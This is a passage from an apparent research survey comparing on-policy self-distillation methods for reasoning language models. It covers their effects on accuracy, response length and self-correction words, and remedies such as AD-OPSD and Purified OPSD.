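| Qwen3, 8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo, 7B | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

Repeating the training with three random seeds always gave a score below the untrained model's, though for OLMo the loss is small.

The 4,096-token limit on training rollouts cannot be the only cause of the students' decline, though it may have made them less likely to reason at length. In a control under the same limit, the smallest Qwen3 model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when an 8-billion-parameter teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given the solution.

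The drop in performance depended on how long the models could write at test time. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or better. With 32,000 or more, they did no better or fell behind, and their responses were about 20% shorter. When the teacher saw only the final answer, both the gains under tight limits and the losses under generous ones were smaller. Under a tight limit, it is reasonable to favor short responses, as π+ would too, because a long check can use up the tokens needed to finish. But the trained models wrongly stay brief even when they have tokens to spare.

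Kaur and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning could branch, counting a position as a fork when the most likely next token had a probability below 0.25. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, the median share of forks was about 8.3% without privileged context and 3.5% with a full solution. For an instruction-tuned model, which answers without a long trace, the share stayed near 6%. Because π+ barely changes most tokens, it should leave most forks in place.

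A teacher with privileged context gave some words of self-correction very low scores. In a rollout that ended correctly, it scored one "but" at −12.7 and one "Maybe" at −1.6. These are selected examples, but the trained models did use such words less. Across 7,200 pairs of responses from before and after training, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, words for backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. The last two rates changed so little that most of the drop in the total number of backtracking words and hedges must come from shorter responses. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements do not establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

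### Losses with longer responses

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on four competitions fell from 53.5% to 50.7% with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. Their responses also became 18% longer. The next table shows results for two thinking models trained on rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens, with different texts in the teacher's prompt.

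| Text in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3 1.7B: accuracy | Tokens | OLMo 7B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 34.0 | 18,600 | 63.5 | 18,700 |
| Final answer | 35.1 | 26,500 | 57.6 | 24,200 |
| Another problem's solution | 36.8 | 22,500 | 59.5 | 23,200 |
| Full solution | 35.3 | 22,400 | 58.8 | 21,700 |
| Reasoning trace and solution | 30.8 | 18,600 | 58.6 | 20,800 |

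As in the other two studies, students wrote less when their teacher saw more of the right solution. But none of them wrote less than the untrained model, and accuracy did not follow the same order as length. Adding the reasoning trace clearly reduced the Qwen model's accuracy, whereas the OLMo model lost about as much accuracy whatever text its teacher saw, including a solution to another problem.

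OLMo's score fell about as much when the teacher was given wrong answers as when it was given correct ones. On problems with whole-number answers, OLMo scored 57.4% with correct answers, and 58.9% and 56.9% with two kinds of wrong answers. If the teacher's confidence causes the loss, that confidence must come from having any answer in the prompt, whether or not it is correct.

Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to confidence. After training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.9%, and the share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 97.1% to 86.4%. Responses without a readable answer could account for much of the lost accuracy.

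Longer training rollouts made results worse. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's gain from 4.1 points to 1.3. The other two models, which already got worse with training at 256 tokens, declined further at 1,024. The 4-billion-parameter model's drop grew from 1.4 points to 4.4, and OLMo's from 2.7 to 4.7. Before training, teacher and student disagreed mostly near the start of a response. When the training loss covered only 256 tokens of each rollout, using the first 256 produced the best student and using the last 256 produced the worst. The later part of a long trace therefore seems to offer little useful guidance.

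The study does not establish why responses became longer in its experiments but shorter in those of Kaur and colleagues. The two studies used different losses and different rollout limits, and either difference could matter.

### Doubt words as cause or symptom

The most direct evidence that suppressing doubt words can hurt a model comes from an experiment without a teacher. Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but capped the credit for their ten doubt words at −0.5, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and less accurate than under ordinary GRPO. The drop in accuracy was smaller than with SDPO, so SDPO's drop may have other causes too, though Kim and colleagues suggest that their list misses many expressions of doubt.

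If the missing doubt words were the main problem, restoring them should restore accuracy. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They use "thinking collapse" to mean a sharp fall in doubt words per 1,000 tokens. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode and chose which tokens to leave out of the loss based on how uncertain the student was about them.

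| Training | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 38.1 |
| OPSD on all tokens | 7.9 | 33.9 |
| Without the most uncertain 20% | 9.8 | 31.4 |
| Without the most uncertain half | 10.7 | 33.9 |
| Without the least uncertain half | 7.6 | 31.9 |

The suppression clearly comes from the uncertain tokens, because leaving the most uncertain half out of training brought the doubt words back completely. Accuracy, however, stayed where ordinary OPSD had left it. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the student also losing the teacher's corrections at those tokens. That could explain why the student failed to improve, but not why it ended four points below a model that had received no corrections. Training on the remaining tokens must also do harm, unless the difference is noise from a thirty-question test.

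A narrower intervention also failed to help. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* removed or reduced the loss at correction words, which barely changed how often the student used them and did not raise accuracy. This is weaker evidence about long reasoning, because the student answered directly during training. Removing the loss at a word such as "Wait" also leaves the loss on the surrounding words in place, so the student may still learn to write text in which "Wait" would be out of place.

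An increase in doubt words can also be a bad sign. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted these words in a set of test responses during standard OPSD. The total fell from 73,000 to 40,000 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the DeepSeek model it rose from 71,000 to 115,000, almost entirely because "Wait" went from 34,000 to 83,000, which they interpreted as empty repetition. Neither model gained more than half a point on average. Distillation from a separate teacher can have a similar effect. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), students' rollouts grew longer and came to contain more self-correction words than the teacher's.

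Counting doubt words is a poor way to measure self-correction, because a "Wait" that uncovers a mistake counts the same as one that changes nothing.

### Protecting the model's own reasoning

Peng and colleagues' remedy, AD-OPSD, keeps some of the teacher's influence at uncertain tokens instead of removing it. It acts on the 20% of tokens where the student is least certain. If the student gave the token it wrote a higher probability, p, than the teacher's probability, t, the training target becomes a mixture of the teacher's predictions and those of the untrained model. The untrained model gets the weight

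U = 1 / (1 + exp(−p · log(p/t))),

which is always at least one half and grows with the disagreement. Suppose the student and the untrained model both give "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.05. Then U is 0.70, and the target probability is 0.29 instead of 0.05.

AD-OPSD averaged 70.2% on four mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 67.0% for OPSD and 69.2% without training. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, AD-OPSD averaged 51.8%, OPSD 47.7% and the untrained model 49.8%. With a small DeepSeek model, AD-OPSD matched the untrained model. The method therefore mostly prevents the drop in accuracy seen with OPSD, and its gains over the untrained Qwen3 models are modest.

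With AD-OPSD, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 40.6%, above the untrained model's, although its doubt words recovered only to 8.6 per 1,000 tokens, with most still missing. Masking had restored the doubt words but not the accuracy. Keeping the student close to the untrained model at uncertain tokens seems to matter more than keeping any particular vocabulary.

Purified OPSD tries to remove the part of the teacher's advice that comes from the reference alone. It runs the untrained model over the student's rollout three times, with different prompts. Let B be its next-token distribution given only the problem, T its distribution given the problem and the solution, and R its distribution given only the solution. The student then learns to match the target

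P(v) ∝ B(v) · T(v) / R(v),

with a limit on extreme ratios. If B gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the solution lowers it to 0.1 in both T and R, the ratio is the same for "Wait" as for its alternatives, and the target stays at 0.3.

The division can also remove useful corrections. In the derivative exercise, a model given only the solution would probably assign the missing bracket as high a probability as the teacher does, so the target would return to the student's 50%.

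Even so, Purified OPSD does better than standard OPSD. Across four models in thinking mode and two sets of training problems, Shen and colleagues found that it raised the average score over three competitions by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while standard OPSD changed the average by between −2.3 and +0.5. They report the best of several checkpoints for both methods, which inflates the gains over the untrained models but doesn't favor Purified OPSD over standard OPSD. With Purified OPSD, doubt words stayed near their original level, and the extra passes added less than 10% to the training time.

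Qiu and Agarwal, who measured their smaller gains on mathematics at a fixed step, also compared the methods on programming. After 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 4.5 points higher with Purified OPSD than with standard OPSD on LiveCodeBench and 6.6 points higher on CodeContests. With standard OPSD, the model had improved at first, then got worse as more of its responses reached the length limit. On mathematics, switching from standard to Purified OPSD partway through a run restored the model's accuracy, while switching from Purified to standard left it less accurate than the untrained model.

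Shen and colleagues conclude that standard OPSD fails because students memorise the reference. Their evidence is that the difference between R and the student was larger than the teacher's whole update. But R comes from a model that has not seen the problem, and much of the difference may be due to the missing problem rather than the solution.

The same feature makes it uncertain why the method works. If the reference were empty, T would equal B, and R would be the model's prediction without the problem or a solution. The target would then be proportional to B²/R, which favours tokens that the problem makes more likely. Purified OPSD would therefore still change the student, whereas standard OPSD in matched modes would not. Part of purified OPSD's gain may come from this increased weight on the problem. Training it with a different problem's solution would show how much of the gain depends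 on having the matching solution.

### When shorter reasoning keeps its accuracy

Writing shorter responses does not necessarily make a student less accurate. In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry experiments, SDPO shortened responses while accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the range of problems. The chemistry set has six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing, whereas their mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems and they tested on different problems.

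They checked this by training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored below GRPO even on the training problems. On new competition problems, SDPO scored lowest after training on the fewest problems, and it stayed below the untrained model even with the full training set. These results are consistent with π+, since checking adds little to the chance of success on a familiar type of problem and more on a new one.

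Brevity can also be taught without showing the teacher an answer. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) describes CRISP, in which the teacher's only extra context is an instruction to be concise. Kim and colleagues cite a 57% to 59% reduction in tokens on MATH-500 for this approach. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each of the student's tokens under a low-effort and a high-effort reasoning prompt, and uses the difference as credit. On nine benchmarks with images, this substantially shortened the reasoning without hurting performance. Such teachers still have to solve the problem themselves, so they need to check their work as much as the student does.

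A model can express less doubt and still become more accurate, even when its teacher has privileged information. In *AMR-SD* (2026), the untrained model used 141 reflection words per response on AIME 2024, often without reaching a solution. The paper's method reduced this to 105 and improved accuracy. In RLSD, the teacher sees the answer and the verifier decides the direction of each update. RLSD reduced the count to 74, so letting the verifier decide the direction does not preserve reflection words.

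However, compression can lower performance. *Compress-Distill* (2026) had one model shorten a larger model's correct reasoning before students trained on it. The students' reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter, but at every size they scored lower than students trained on the original text. Some of that loss may come from the training method, since the students learned by imitation and not from their own rollouts, but the result shows that shortening correct reasoning can remove something a student needs.
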